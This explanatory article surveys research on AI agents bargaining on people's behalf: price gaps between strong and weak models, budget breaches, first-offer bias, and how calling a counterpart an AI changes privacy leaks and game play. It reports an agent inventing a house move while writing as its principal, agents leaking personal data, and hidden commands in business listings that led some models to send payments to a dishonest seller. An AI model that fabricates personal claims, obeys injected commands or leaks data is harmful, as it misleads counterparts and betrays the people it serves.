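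Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. They may also have noticed and not cared much. A participant comparing two results would probably think more about whether the agent had bought a book she wanted than about a couple of dollars on the price. But these participants could see the results of all four markets. A customer in a real market never would, so someone who gets $38 for a broken bike has no way to learn that another agent would have got $65.

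### Instructions to haggle hard

Some participants wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while one told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, what sellers received or what buyers paid. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but those sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference was around $1.

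These results can't rule out a modest effect, because participants chose their own instructions and a sample of 69 could miss a real difference of a dollar. A much larger experiment did find that style matters. In Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues' *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), entrants to an international competition wrote and refined prompts for agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share of the value.

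Dominance did not always work. MIT Sloan, the business school where the competition began, describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from negotiations with it.

The two findings are compatible. A competitor who polishes a whole negotiating strategy changes more than an employee who adds one sentence to an interview, and 180,000 negotiations can reveal effects too small to detect in a few hundred sales. For *Project Swap*, Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model still affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. Instructions probably matter, but a user with a weak model can't expect to make up the difference by telling it to be tough.

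### The move to a new home

One agent in the office market offered a free day with its principal's dog instead of an object, which led to a surprisingly long discussion with another employee's agent. At one point the agent of an employee called Alé apologised for a slow reply because "life got busy with moving into my new place", and added that it now had "a whole conversation-starting chair situation".

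The agent had made this up. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person chatting online and had not fully registered that it was an AI agent. The excuse fits this explanation, because people who answer a listing late tend to apologise and blame their busy lives, and a model trained on human writing has seen many such messages. An agent that software calls on in random order has no reason to apologise for a gap between messages. Researchers could test the explanation by replaying the conversation with an instruction to write openly as Alé's AI agent and checking whether Claude still mentions the new home.

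Part of the trouble may be that the agents didn't use "I" consistently. When Rowan's agent advertised a painted cardboard jack-o'-lantern as an "original piece I made myself", "I" meant Rowan, who had presumably painted it. Alé's agent used "I" for an invented version of Alé with a new address. An agent that writes in its principal's voice but knows little about its principal's life has to either stay vague or invent something.

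Mikaela's agent used "I" to refer to itself. She had told it to buy itself a present for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that the gift was for Claude. The seller's agent expressed delight that they would go to "a fellow Claude". The balls stayed in the office on Claude's behalf.

These agents wrote openly as machines, in the same market and under the same arrangements as Alé's. However, Mikaela's instruction made it hard to avoid mentioning that the buyer was an AI, because the purchase made no sense otherwise. A conversation about a day out with a dog gives an agent no such reason to mention it. The two exchanges suggest that the topic of a conversation can affect whether an agent presents itself as human, though two anecdotes can't show how often this happens.

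The invention did no harm here, and the outing with the dog took place. The same habit would be costly in a sale where the buyer relies on the seller's account. If Celine's agent had written that it only rode the bike on Sundays, a buyer might have paid more because of a made-up detail.

Everyone in the office knew that agents wrote all the messages, so the study can't show whether the story about the move would have fooled anyone, or whether prices change when an agent or its principal believes a person is at the other end. It does show that an agent can start writing as if it were a person without being asked to. A colleague who read the same apology in an ordinary Slack channel would have had no reason to doubt that Alé had moved.

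### A simulated shop

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated something closer to a disguised exchange. The buyer's agent was told to begin "naturally without revealing your role as a negotiation assistant". The prompts for both agents called the exchange "a real conversation between a buyer and a seller" and forbade unfilled placeholders such as "[Your Name]", which often reveal that a machine wrote the message. The researchers did not test agents that disclosed what they were, so their results do not isolate the effect of concealment.

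The experiment used 100 real products, including cars, electronics and houses, with their retail prices. GPT-4o estimated each product's wholesale price, meaning what the seller had paid for it. For a Toyota Camry that retailed at $26,995, the estimate was $21,596, exactly 80% of retail. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale price and only the buyer's agent knew the budget. The buyer's agent wrote first. After each round, GPT-4o identified the current price and judged whether the buyer had accepted, refused or wanted to continue. A negotiation that reached 30 rounds counted as a refusal.

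Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family played both buyer and seller, each against every model including itself. For each of 50 products, the researchers tried five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale price, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. With the lowest budget, no acceptable deal exists, so the agents should walk away.

In the formulas below, *R* is the retail price, *W* the wholesale price, *B* the buyer's budget and *P* the final price:

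| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Price reduction rate | (*R* − *P*) / *R* |
| Total profit | Sum of (*P* − *W*) over completed deals |
| Relative profit | Total profit / total profit of the least profitable model |
| Profit rate | Average of (*P* − *W*) / *W* over completed deals |
| Deal rate | Completed deals / all negotiations |
| Out-of-budget rate | Deals with *P* > *B* / all negotiations |
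| Out-of-wholesale rate | Deals with *P* < *W* / all negotiations |
| Overpayment rate | Deals with *P* > *R* / completed deals |
| Deadlock rate | Negotiations that reach 30 rounds undecided / all negotiations |

If a buyer with a budget of $24,000 pays $25,000 for the Camry, the price reduction rate is 7.4%, the seller makes $3,404, and the profit rate is 15.8%. The deal counts as out of budget, but not as overpayment, because the price is below retail.

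OpenAI's o3 bargained hardest as both buyer and seller, but it closed relatively few deals as a seller. GPT-4.1 earned the most in total, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, the least profitable seller. An agent that holds out for the best price on every sale can therefore earn less than one that gives some buyers a discount.

### The price of a weak agent, in cars

To put a figure on unequal bargaining, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared it with three weaker ones. They used only the 39 cases in which all seven pairings reached a deal. This table applies the average discounts from those cases to the Camry:

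| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount | Price of the Camry | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $25,346 | $3,750 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $26,188 | $4,592 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | $26,147 | $4,551 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | $25,624 | $4,028 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $22,311 | $715 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.09% | $23,461 | $1,865 |
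| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.27% | $23,953 | $2,357 |

The researchers report that buyers with a weak agent paid about 1–2% more than in the even match, and that sellers with a weak agent earned 7–14% less. These percentages compare the prices buyers paid, but the researchers describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, as does Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary from the university where two of them work. A seller has to cover the wholesale cost out of the price, so the published figures greatly understate how much of their profit these sellers lose. On the Camry, switching the seller's agent from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-3.5 lowers the price by 12% and the profit by 81%.

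The car is only an illustration, since the discounts are averages over very different products. The reported percentages are also of little use for judging phone sales. They are based on payments that averaged $1.4 million in the even match, so expensive houses must account for most of that average.

The seller's choice of model mattered more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller. GPT-3.5 apparently gave a large discount to almost any buyer that asked, so a skilled buyer could gain little more. A small shop that uses a cheap agent to sell may be taking a bigger risk than a shopper who uses one to buy.

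### Broken budgets, overpayment and deadlock

Agents also made mistakes that no principal would want, regardless of who they were bargaining with. In Stanford HAI's example, a buyer had $500 for an iPhone that normally sells for $1,000, and the buyer's agent accepted an offer of $900.

Qwen2.5 7B exceeded its budget in 11.76% of all negotiations and GPT-3.5 in 6.25%, while the other seven models stayed below 5%. These overall rates understate the danger to people with little money, because all the violations came at the three budgets below the retail price. With equal numbers of negotiations at each budget level, Qwen2.5 7B must have overspent in about 20% of the negotiations at those three levels.

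Agents that haggled well didn't always keep to their limits. o3, which bargained hard, exceeded its budget in 2.73% of negotiations, compared with 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini. Sellers' agents also broke their limits by selling below cost, in 7.91% of negotiations for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.31% for o4-mini, usually when the buyer claimed to have a very low budget.

Buyers overpaid mostly when they had more money than the product cost. In conversations that Zhu and colleagues read, the seller's agent asked about the budget early, and the buyer's agent revealed it despite being told not to unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that figure, even when it was above the retail price, and the buyer accepted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this mistake. Rowan's cowboy agent ran on a later and stronger model and still revealed its limit without being asked.

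Buyers' agents also got smaller discounts when they had larger budgets, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points. The researchers infer that a generous budget makes an agent settle early. That is plausible, but the design also accounts for part of the gap. An agent with a budget of $22,000 can't buy the Camry without a discount of at least 18.5%, so every purchase it completes has at least that discount. A cleaner test would compare a budget at the retail price with one 20% above it, since neither forces a discount.

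In a deadlock, the buyer's agent keeps asking for a lower price after the seller has named a final one, until the 30 rounds run out. This was most common among weaker models buying on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5 7B. Unlike agents that keep thanking each other, these agents could have ended the conversation with a yes or a no. A deadlock wastes computing time, but the buyer keeps its money, so it does less harm than a deal the buyer can't afford.

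### Taking the first offer

Buyers in the simulated shop faced one seller at a time. Agents in a larger market must also decide which sellers to ask and which offer to accept. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market that Microsoft built, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025).

A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase with the formula

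*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is the value to the customer of getting everything she asked for, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. They set *V* at twice the average price of the food. If flautas cost $11 on average, a plate for $10 at the right kind of restaurant scores 22 − 10 = 12. The same plate without live music scores −10.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score when their search tool returned the three best matches. Scores were lower with ordinary search, and fell further as the list of results grew. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, the total score fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't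 improve its score.

The clearest finding was that every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some tests. GPT-4.1 was the least biased when hiring contractors, but it still took the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues report that a first offer typically had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a third.

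A customer gains nothing by waiting for a second offer if the businesses are identical. They were identical in a companion test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of a list, and may have been here too. Taking the first offer hurts the customer when offers differ, as they do in the full market, where an agent that writes to many unsuitable restaurants is likely to hear from one of them first. The researchers suggest this as a reason why longer lists led to worse choices.

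A business that knows about this bias has more reason to answer quickly than to lower its prices. An owner typing replies could hardly match an agent's speed, so the bias would also push businesses to have agents reply for them. In the Lisbon example, the hotel's agent answered in two minutes. If the traveller's agent had this bias, a cheaper hotel whose manager read the enquiry after lunch would probably have lost the booking.

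Some models were also easy to mislead. The researchers added invented awards, fake reviews and hidden commands to some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

### Whether better models will remove the losses

All these models are now well behind the best, and the evidence mostly suggests that losses from outright mistakes, such as breaking a budget or paying above the retail price, will disappear as agents improve. Among the models in the simulated shop, stronger bargainers tended to make fewer mistakes (correlation −0.67). In a later benchmark with more than 110 negotiation tasks, summarised in the blog post *LLMs better sellers than buyers*, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 closed every deal without running out of time, while the small model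 Llama 3.1 8B ran out of time in nearly half of its negotiations. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports that its agents outperform trained business students in another negotiation test.

In the simulated shop, a perfect agent would close no deals when the budget is below the wholesale price, so closing every deal is not always a good result. A company testing whether its agent is safe should therefore include some offers the agent ought to refuse.

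Developers can prevent many of these mistakes without better models. Payment software can reject any purchase above the budget, whatever the agent has agreed to, and a shopping service can keep the customer's true limit out of the agent's prompt so the agent can't reveal it. The habit of accepting the first offer may need a similar fix, because more capable models didn't clearly do it less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted nearly every trick, was among the models that always took the first offer in some tests. Software could easily require the agent to collect three offers before paying.

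The gap between two agents is harder to close. When two parties haggle only over price, every dollar one gains is a dollar the other loses. As a rough model, suppose that

*P* = *M* + *k* × (*s* − *b*)

where *M* is the price that two equally skilled agents would reach, *s* and *b* are the skill of the seller's and the buyer's agent, and *k* is the number of dollars that a point of skill is worth. If both agents improve by ten points, the price stays exactly where it was. A buyer with next year's cheap model might bargain better than anyone can today and still overpay, because the seller has next year's expensive one. Haiku didn't need to blunder to sell Celine's bike for $38. It only had to bargain less well than Opus.

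The gap could still shrink. Extra skill may be worth little past some point, for example once both agents can look up what similar bikes have sold for and the buyer can easily go elsewhere. In the formula, *k* would then approach zero. The published experiments show little sign of this so far. In the simulated shop, Qwen models kept getting better deals as they grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Differences seem to remain even among the leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports on research into which of five leading models comes out ahead when two agents bargain, though the announcement didn't name the winner.

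Competition between sellers, or a marketplace that supplies the same agent to both sides, could reduce the advantage of having the better model. Knowing what the other side is using could also reduce it. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers behind the simulated shop, told Stanford HAI that it would help if firms were more open about their use of AI. A shopper who believes she is writing to a human sales assistant has no reason to wonder whether her own agent is good enough.

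Developers also have to decide how far a strong agent should press its advantage. A lawyer may fight hard for a client, but professional duties limit the methods they can use. According to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026), Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it sends out its own agents to negotiate.

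## What changes when a model is told its counterpart is an AI

Other researchers have tested how much it matters when an agent mistakes an AI counterpart for a person, which the office market and the simulated shop can't show. They kept the model and the task the same and changed only the label, meaning the words in the instructions that describe the counterpart. If the hotel's agent in the Lisbon example treats "a guest" differently from "a guest's AI agent", that difference is the effect of mistaking the AI agent for a guest.

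The label doesn't have to be true, and some of these experiments have no counterpart at all, so differences in a counterpart's behavior can't affect the result. But these experiments measure a model's reaction to a description, which may not match its reaction after ten emails with a real agent.

### Leaking personal data

In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) tested whether models guard personal data less carefully when an AI agent will receive it. They gave each model a request for information, a file of invented records containing details such as diagnoses and Social Security numbers, and a policy on handling them. One sentence in the system prompt described the recipient as either a human using a secure portal or an automated AI agent in a chain of agents. The model had to reply in plain text or in JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange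 data.

The 222 scenarios covered healthcare, finance, legal work and company records. In each of the four conditions, three models responded to all 222 scenarios and Mistral Large responded to 200, for 3,464 responses in total. A response counted as a leak if it revealed any personal data beyond what the policy allowed.

| Model | Leak rate to a human, plain text | Change with agent label (points) | Leak rate to a human, JSON | Change with agent label (points) |
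|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.2% | +7.2 | 80.2% | +10.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | +12.6 | 91.4% | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.0% | +23.0 | 69.4% | −9.5 |
| Mistral Large | 94.0% | +2.5 | 90.0% | +2.5 |
| Average | 83.3% | +11.5 | 82.6% | +0.6 |

In plain text, the agent label raised the average leak rate by 11.5 percentage points, and by 23 points for Llama. Sometimes a model masked a Social Security number for the human but wrote it out in full for the agent.

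With JSON, the agent label hardly changed the average leak rate, and El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that the format restores some of the model's caution. But the label raised Claude's leak rate by about 10 points and lowered Llama's by about as much, so a developer who switches to JSON for safety should test their particular model first.

The leak rates are high because the scenarios were designed to extract data. In a gentler test, the models leaked 12% of the time. The high rates also left some models little room to get worse. In the legal and company scenarios, over 96% of plain-text responses leaked even to a human, while in healthcare the rate rose from 59% with a human to 83% with an AI. The 11.5-point difference was therefore measured under pressure, and the effect on an ordinary booking could be larger or smaller.

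### An agent, or anyone technical

The two descriptions differed in more than the word "agent", since one suggested a customer at a screen and the other a piece of technical machinery. To separate the effect of the "agent" label from that of the technical description, El Yagoubi and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that changes one factor to see whether it matters. They added a third recipient, a human software engineer with an ID code and a data workflow much like the agent's, and ran 100 scenarios on GPT-4o.

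GPT-4o leaked an average of 4.2 pieces of data to the ordinary human, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. Three quarters of the increase appeared with the engineer, whose description didn't mention AI, and the remaining gap between engineer and agent could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The difference between the ordinary human and the agent is well supported (p = 0.006), but the evidence for a difference between the two humans is weaker (p = 0.03) and would not be significant after the usual correction for three comparisons. A technical setting may be enough to make GPT-4o less careful, and the data can't show whether describing the counterpart as an AI has any further effect.

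Llama 3.3 70B showed the largest effect in the main experiment, a rise from 68% to 91% over 222 scenarios, but its ablation found no significant effect (p = 0.56). El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that Llama resists the effect entirely, which is hard to reconcile with the main result. The ablation could also have been too small to detect the effect. The 23-point rise is a poor headline figure because Llama is the only model whose ablation did not confirm the effect. GPT-4o's increase of 12.6 points has better support.

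The proposed mechanism is more speculative. In a language model, attention heads control how much each earlier piece of text influences the next. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that safety training produces some heads that hold back personal data, and that these are less active when the reader is an agent. In a pilot on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was not in the main experiment, 229 of 1,024 heads were more active when the recipient was human. Switching off one of them made the model reveal a Social Security number to a human, and copying activity from the human version into the agent version restored its caution.

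This is suggestive, but switching off part of a model can disrupt it in many ways, and one small model may not work like the others. The researchers present the mechanism as a hypothesis to test. They also give a simpler possible explanation, which is that people rated the models' conversations with humans during training and penalised leaks there, so the models had less training in being careful with machines.

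Models can refuse requests more often when the user claims to be an AI agent. *PowerBench* (2026) rewrote requests from a human so that the user made this claim. The change roughly doubled the odds of refusal for requests that would shift power to someone and raised them by 43% for the comparison requests.

The two experiments differ in what the counterpart wanted and in who described it. In the privacy test, the system prompt presented the agent as part of the same operation. In *PowerBench*, an unknown user claimed to be an AI. A model could reasonably trust the first agent more than the second. An agent that writes to a hotel is closer to the second case, since the hotel doesn't vouch for it in its instructions to the model.

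### Guessing two thirds of the average

Labels can also change what a model expects its counterpart to do. Economists have long studied such expectations with a game in which every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins.

A player who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33.3. One who expects the others to reason that far picks two thirds of 33.3, or 22.2, and the next step gives 14.8. After *k* steps the guess is

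50 × (2/3)^*k*

which falls below 1 after ten steps and keeps approaching zero. The argument doesn't depend on starting at 50. No average can exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7 and no higher guess makes sense. If everyone realises this, the target can't exceed 44.4, and so on down to zero. When all the players choose zero, none of them can do better by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

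Zero is a good choice only if the other players reason equally far. If most of them stop after a step or two and their guesses average 30, the winning number is about 20, and a player who picks zero may lose to someone who thought more about what the others would pick.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave this game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt described fictitious opponents as "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you", and each model answered 50 times with each label, for 4,200 trials.

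Kim found that 21 models guessed lower against AIs than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Twelve of them typically guessed 0 against AIs, while others lowered their guesses without reaching 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from 20 to 9.

The count slightly understates how many models guessed lower against other AIs than against humans, because Kim also required that the words "like you" not raise the guess. Gemini 2.0 Flash guessed 16 against humans and 10 against other AIs, but Kim excluded it because it guessed 10.5 against AIs like itself. Including that model and its smaller version, 23 of the 28 models guessed significantly lower against other AIs. Among the other five, GPT-3.5 always favoured 50, and GPT-4.1 nano favoured zero even against humans.

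### Self-awareness or learned expectations

Kim calls the 21 models self-aware only in the sense that they adjust their strategy to the kind of opponent, and makes no claim about consciousness. Kim argues that a model that plays differently against opponents "like you" must be using some representation of its own reasoning.

However, most of the adjustment occurs without any reference to the model itself. Replacing "humans" with "other AI models" lowered the 21 models' guesses by 15.6 points on average, and adding "like you" lowered them by only 1.2 more. In fairness to Kim, twelve of the models were already at zero and couldn't go lower. But "like you" could also suggest that the opponents are recent and capable, which a model could take into account without thinking about itself.

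Learned expectations explain the larger change more simply. Researchers have published results from this game for three decades, and people in their experiments most often guess between 22 and 33. Writers also often portray computers as perfectly logical. A model trained on such text could learn to expect shallow reasoning from people and deep reasoning from machines.

People make the same adjustment. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player version for money. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who chose zero against the models mentioned the models' reasoning ability and, more surprisingly, their willingness to cooperate. The students were acting on their beliefs about machines, so the same adjustment in a model doesn't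 show that it is aware of being an AI. Some of the drop may come from practice, since every student faced the human opponents first.

The students' beliefs were wrong. The versions of ChatGPT and Claude in the experiment both guessed 50. The mistake didn't hurt the students' results, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50.

Kim's models predicted people more accurately than they predicted each other. Two thirds of the students' average is about 19, so a guess of 20 against humans is close to ideal and needn't reflect a low opinion of them. Against AIs, the 28 models guessed 8.6 on average, which makes the winning number about 6. Models do guess lower than people, so most were right to lower their guesses when told they were playing AIs, but the twelve that typically chose zero went too low.

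A label matters less when the best move is the same against a person and a machine. In Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues' *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), 16 models did tasks such as naming a city. In one version they had to match another player's answer, and in the other they had to give a different one. The instructions normally said that the other player was a language model. Changing this to "another person" raised the rate of matching answers by about one percentage point in each version, though the increase in the first version could be chance.

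The models' written reasoning changed and often referred to a human player, but their answers hardly changed, because a famous city is a sensible choice whether the other player is a person or a model. This is a reason to be cautious about using an agent's reasoning to judge whether a disguise mattered. An agent may write about "the guest" throughout a negotiation and still offer the same price it would offer a machine.

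### "Another AI" or the model's own name

Even when a model knows that its counterpart is an AI, it may matter which AI it is. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this with a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by 60%, and the players split it equally. If a player contributes *C* points and the two contribute *T* in total, that player's payoff for the round is

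(10 − *C*) + 1.6 × *T* / 2

Each point in the pot returns 0.8 to both players, so a player who contributes a point loses 0.2 and the partner gains 0.8. Each player ends up with 16 if both contribute everything and 10 if neither contributes. If one gives 8 and the other gives 2, the first ends up with 10 and the second with 16.

GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, a Chinese model. The prompt told each model either that it was playing another AI agent or that it was playing a model with its own name. In the first two studies the name was false, so GPT-4o might read that it was playing GPT-4o when the moves came from Claude. Some prompts also told the model to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff. The table gives the change in average contribution when the prompt used the model's own name, for games in which both players had the same goal:

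| Study and goal | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, collective welfare | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| First study, no stated goal | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| First study, own payoff | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Second study, collective welfare | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Second study, no stated goal | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Second study, own payoff | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

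In the first study, cooperative players gave less and selfish players gave more when their partner was identified by the model's own name. (The selfish pairs gave more according to the paper's table and conclusion, but less according to one passage.) Llama 4 was less consistent when the two players had different goals. Long and Teplica suspect that the models drew on what they knew of their own abilities, since some wrote that both players had similar reasoning skills. A selfish model might then expect its partner to see the benefit of cooperating, while a cooperative one might worry that a clever partner would take advantage.

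The order of sentences in the prompts could also explain the changes. The goal came before the sentence about the opponent when that sentence said "another AI agent", but after it when the sentence used the model's own name. The prompts without a goal didn't have this difference, and they produced the smallest changes. Moving one sentence may not account for a change of three points, but a repeat of the study should keep the order fixed.

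In the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models each round of whom they were playing, and no longer asked for reasoning before each move. The changes in the models' behavior were smaller, and some reversed. In a third study, four copies of the same model played together, so the name they were given for the other players was accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective goal contributed as many as 2.5 points more when given its own name, the opposite of its reaction in the first study. The larger group also changed the incentives, because each point in the pot returned 0.4 points to the player who contributed it.

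These results show that a name can affect cooperation, but not in a direction that a developer could predict. They don't show whether a model would mistake an AI for a person, because neither label described a human. But in 35 rounds of the first study, Claude's reasoning mentioned "the human" unprompted, usually as the person who kept repeating the rules. As in the email threads, the model apparently assumed that a person had written the text in the user role, even in a game against another AI.

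In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two groups and had each agent share out points between two others, where giving more to one meant taking from the other. The agents favoured their own group when both groups were AIs. When the instructions described the other group as human, the agents chose more even splits and showed no significant favouritism.

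Wang and colleagues think that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which the word "human" activates. If this carries over to bargaining, an agent that thinks its counterpart is a person may be more even-handed than its principal would like. A trader could then gain by having her agent pass as human. But the agents that Wang and colleagues studied had no principals to serve, and a clear instruction to get the best price might outweigh the norm.

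### When people know what they face

People who read the thread also see the disclosure. In Anwar and Georgalos's *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 or another person, in sessions that began in March 2026. The instructions truthfully told them which opponent they had. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other got nothing. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

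People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat with it. One chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round made almost no further difference. When they chatted before every round, people cooperated about eight percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games.

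People also seemed to use different strategies with human and AI partners. An estimated 40% of those with a human partner played tit for tat, copying the partner's last move, while nobody played it against GPT-5.2. Unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy against the AI, at 40%, compared with 15% against a person. These estimates are uncertain because the two strategies look the same until somebody defects, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected first.

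Knowing that the partner was an AI didn't prevent cooperation, but the experiment can't show that the knowledge caused it, because GPT-5.2 also behaved differently from a human partner. It nearly always opened by cooperating, and its messages explained its intentions in much more detail. Chats with it could also last 120 seconds, compared with 40 seconds between people. Anwar and Georgalos had no human pairs without chat, so they can't say whether people would have trusted a silent person more than a silent machine.

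In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played in groups of three, where any two players could agree on how to divide 12 points. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but all of them were people, so only the label differed. In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned about 18% less per round. They made slightly fewer deals, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they made.

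Some groups read that the AI was acting on behalf of a human. This barely narrowed the gap, which was about 15 pence a round, compared with 16 pence for an AI acting alone. A principal whose agent honestly identifies itself as an AI could therefore lose money. The result may differ from the prisoner's dilemma because players in that game can both gain by cooperating, while the bargainers were dividing a fixed 12 points. The bargainers' offers also came without explanations like those in GPT-5.2's messages.

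The wording of a disclosure can also matter. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) studied 1,395 people in an auction for a prize of 100 points, where both bidders paid their final bid but only the higher bidder won. They varied what participants read about the opponent separately from whom participants faced, without lying to them. Reading that the opponent was or might be human raised the typical final price by 6.7 points. Reading that it might be an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered the price by 8.8 points, while plain "an AI" had no detectable effect.

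People in a bidding contest might respond less to a short notice that a message comes from an AI than to a description of what the AI is trying to achieve. But in Kim's game, the word "AI" alone changed most of the models' guesses.

### What a notice could change in the Lisbon thread

Suppose the traveller's agent says in its email that it is an AI. The hotel's agent might then stop assuming that its counterpart is tired and wants to finish the booking before dinner, and expect it to compare ten hotels instead. Kim's results suggest that a model can make this kind of adjustment, though it may overestimate how logical the other agent is.

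The same line could also make the hotel's agent less careful. If the agent reacts as GPT-4o did in the privacy test, it might give another guest's phone number to "booking software" after refusing to give it to a person. A human thief could get the number by typing the same line. The line could also have the opposite effect, as *PowerBench* found, and make the hotel's agent refuse a reasonable request.

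A notice in the email would also reach the hotel's manager. A manager who treats AI negotiators the way players did in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment might tell the hotel's agent to offer a smaller discount. Researchers could separate the notice's effect on the agent from its effect on the manager by running live negotiations in which the agent, the manager or both receive it.

Developers can reduce the risk to personal data before that experiment is run. El Yagoubi and colleagues recommend giving a model the same privacy instructions whoever the recipient is, and including conversations between agents in safety training. Both measures still rely on the model's judgement. But the hotel's software can keep other guests' records out of the model's context, so that the agent can't leak them whatever its counterpart claims to be.

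## Easy agreement and new conventions among agents

Two months before the AI Village's agents turned a charity's refusal into an endorsement, they talked each other into a project they couldn't carry out. On 13 August 2025, staff gave the agents a holiday and encouraged them to think of uses for a new feature that would let them ask people to do things in the physical world. Within three days the agents had designed the "Global Data Mosaic", a worldwide data collection project with an entry form that most of the agents couldn't fill in.

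### From a scavenger hunt to 24 time zones

According to Kozobarich, Claude Opus 4 first proposed an artwork large enough to see from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 scaled this down to a scavenger hunt. The agents then took turns calling each other's ideas "brilliant" and adding to them. The plan soon included buried time capsules, a story passed between continents, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure, QR codes and a launch that would follow the sun through 24 time zones. o3 started a flowchart and planned an analytics dashboard and a backup system for entries sent by email.

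Each addition made sense given the one before. A scavenger hunt needs locations, a long list of locations needs data about each one, and a dashboard makes that data easier to read. But no step required an agent to ask who would bury the capsules.

Kozobarich writes that all this took five minutes. AI Digest's *Holiday*, a model-written summary, instead credits o3 with the scavenger hunt and describes hours of work on a simpler photo challenge, which became the Mosaic the next day. In both accounts, the plan kept growing before anyone sent in any data.

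The form took up most of the next two days. o3 could open it, but the other agents got error messages from all four addresses they tried. While o3 worked on the problem, the others wrote documentation and built dashboards for data that didn't exist. A person eventually posted the right link, but a browser fault then stopped most of the agents from typing in the form. The agents had announced a launch date of 20 August, but on 18 August, according to AI Digest, staff gave them a new goal.

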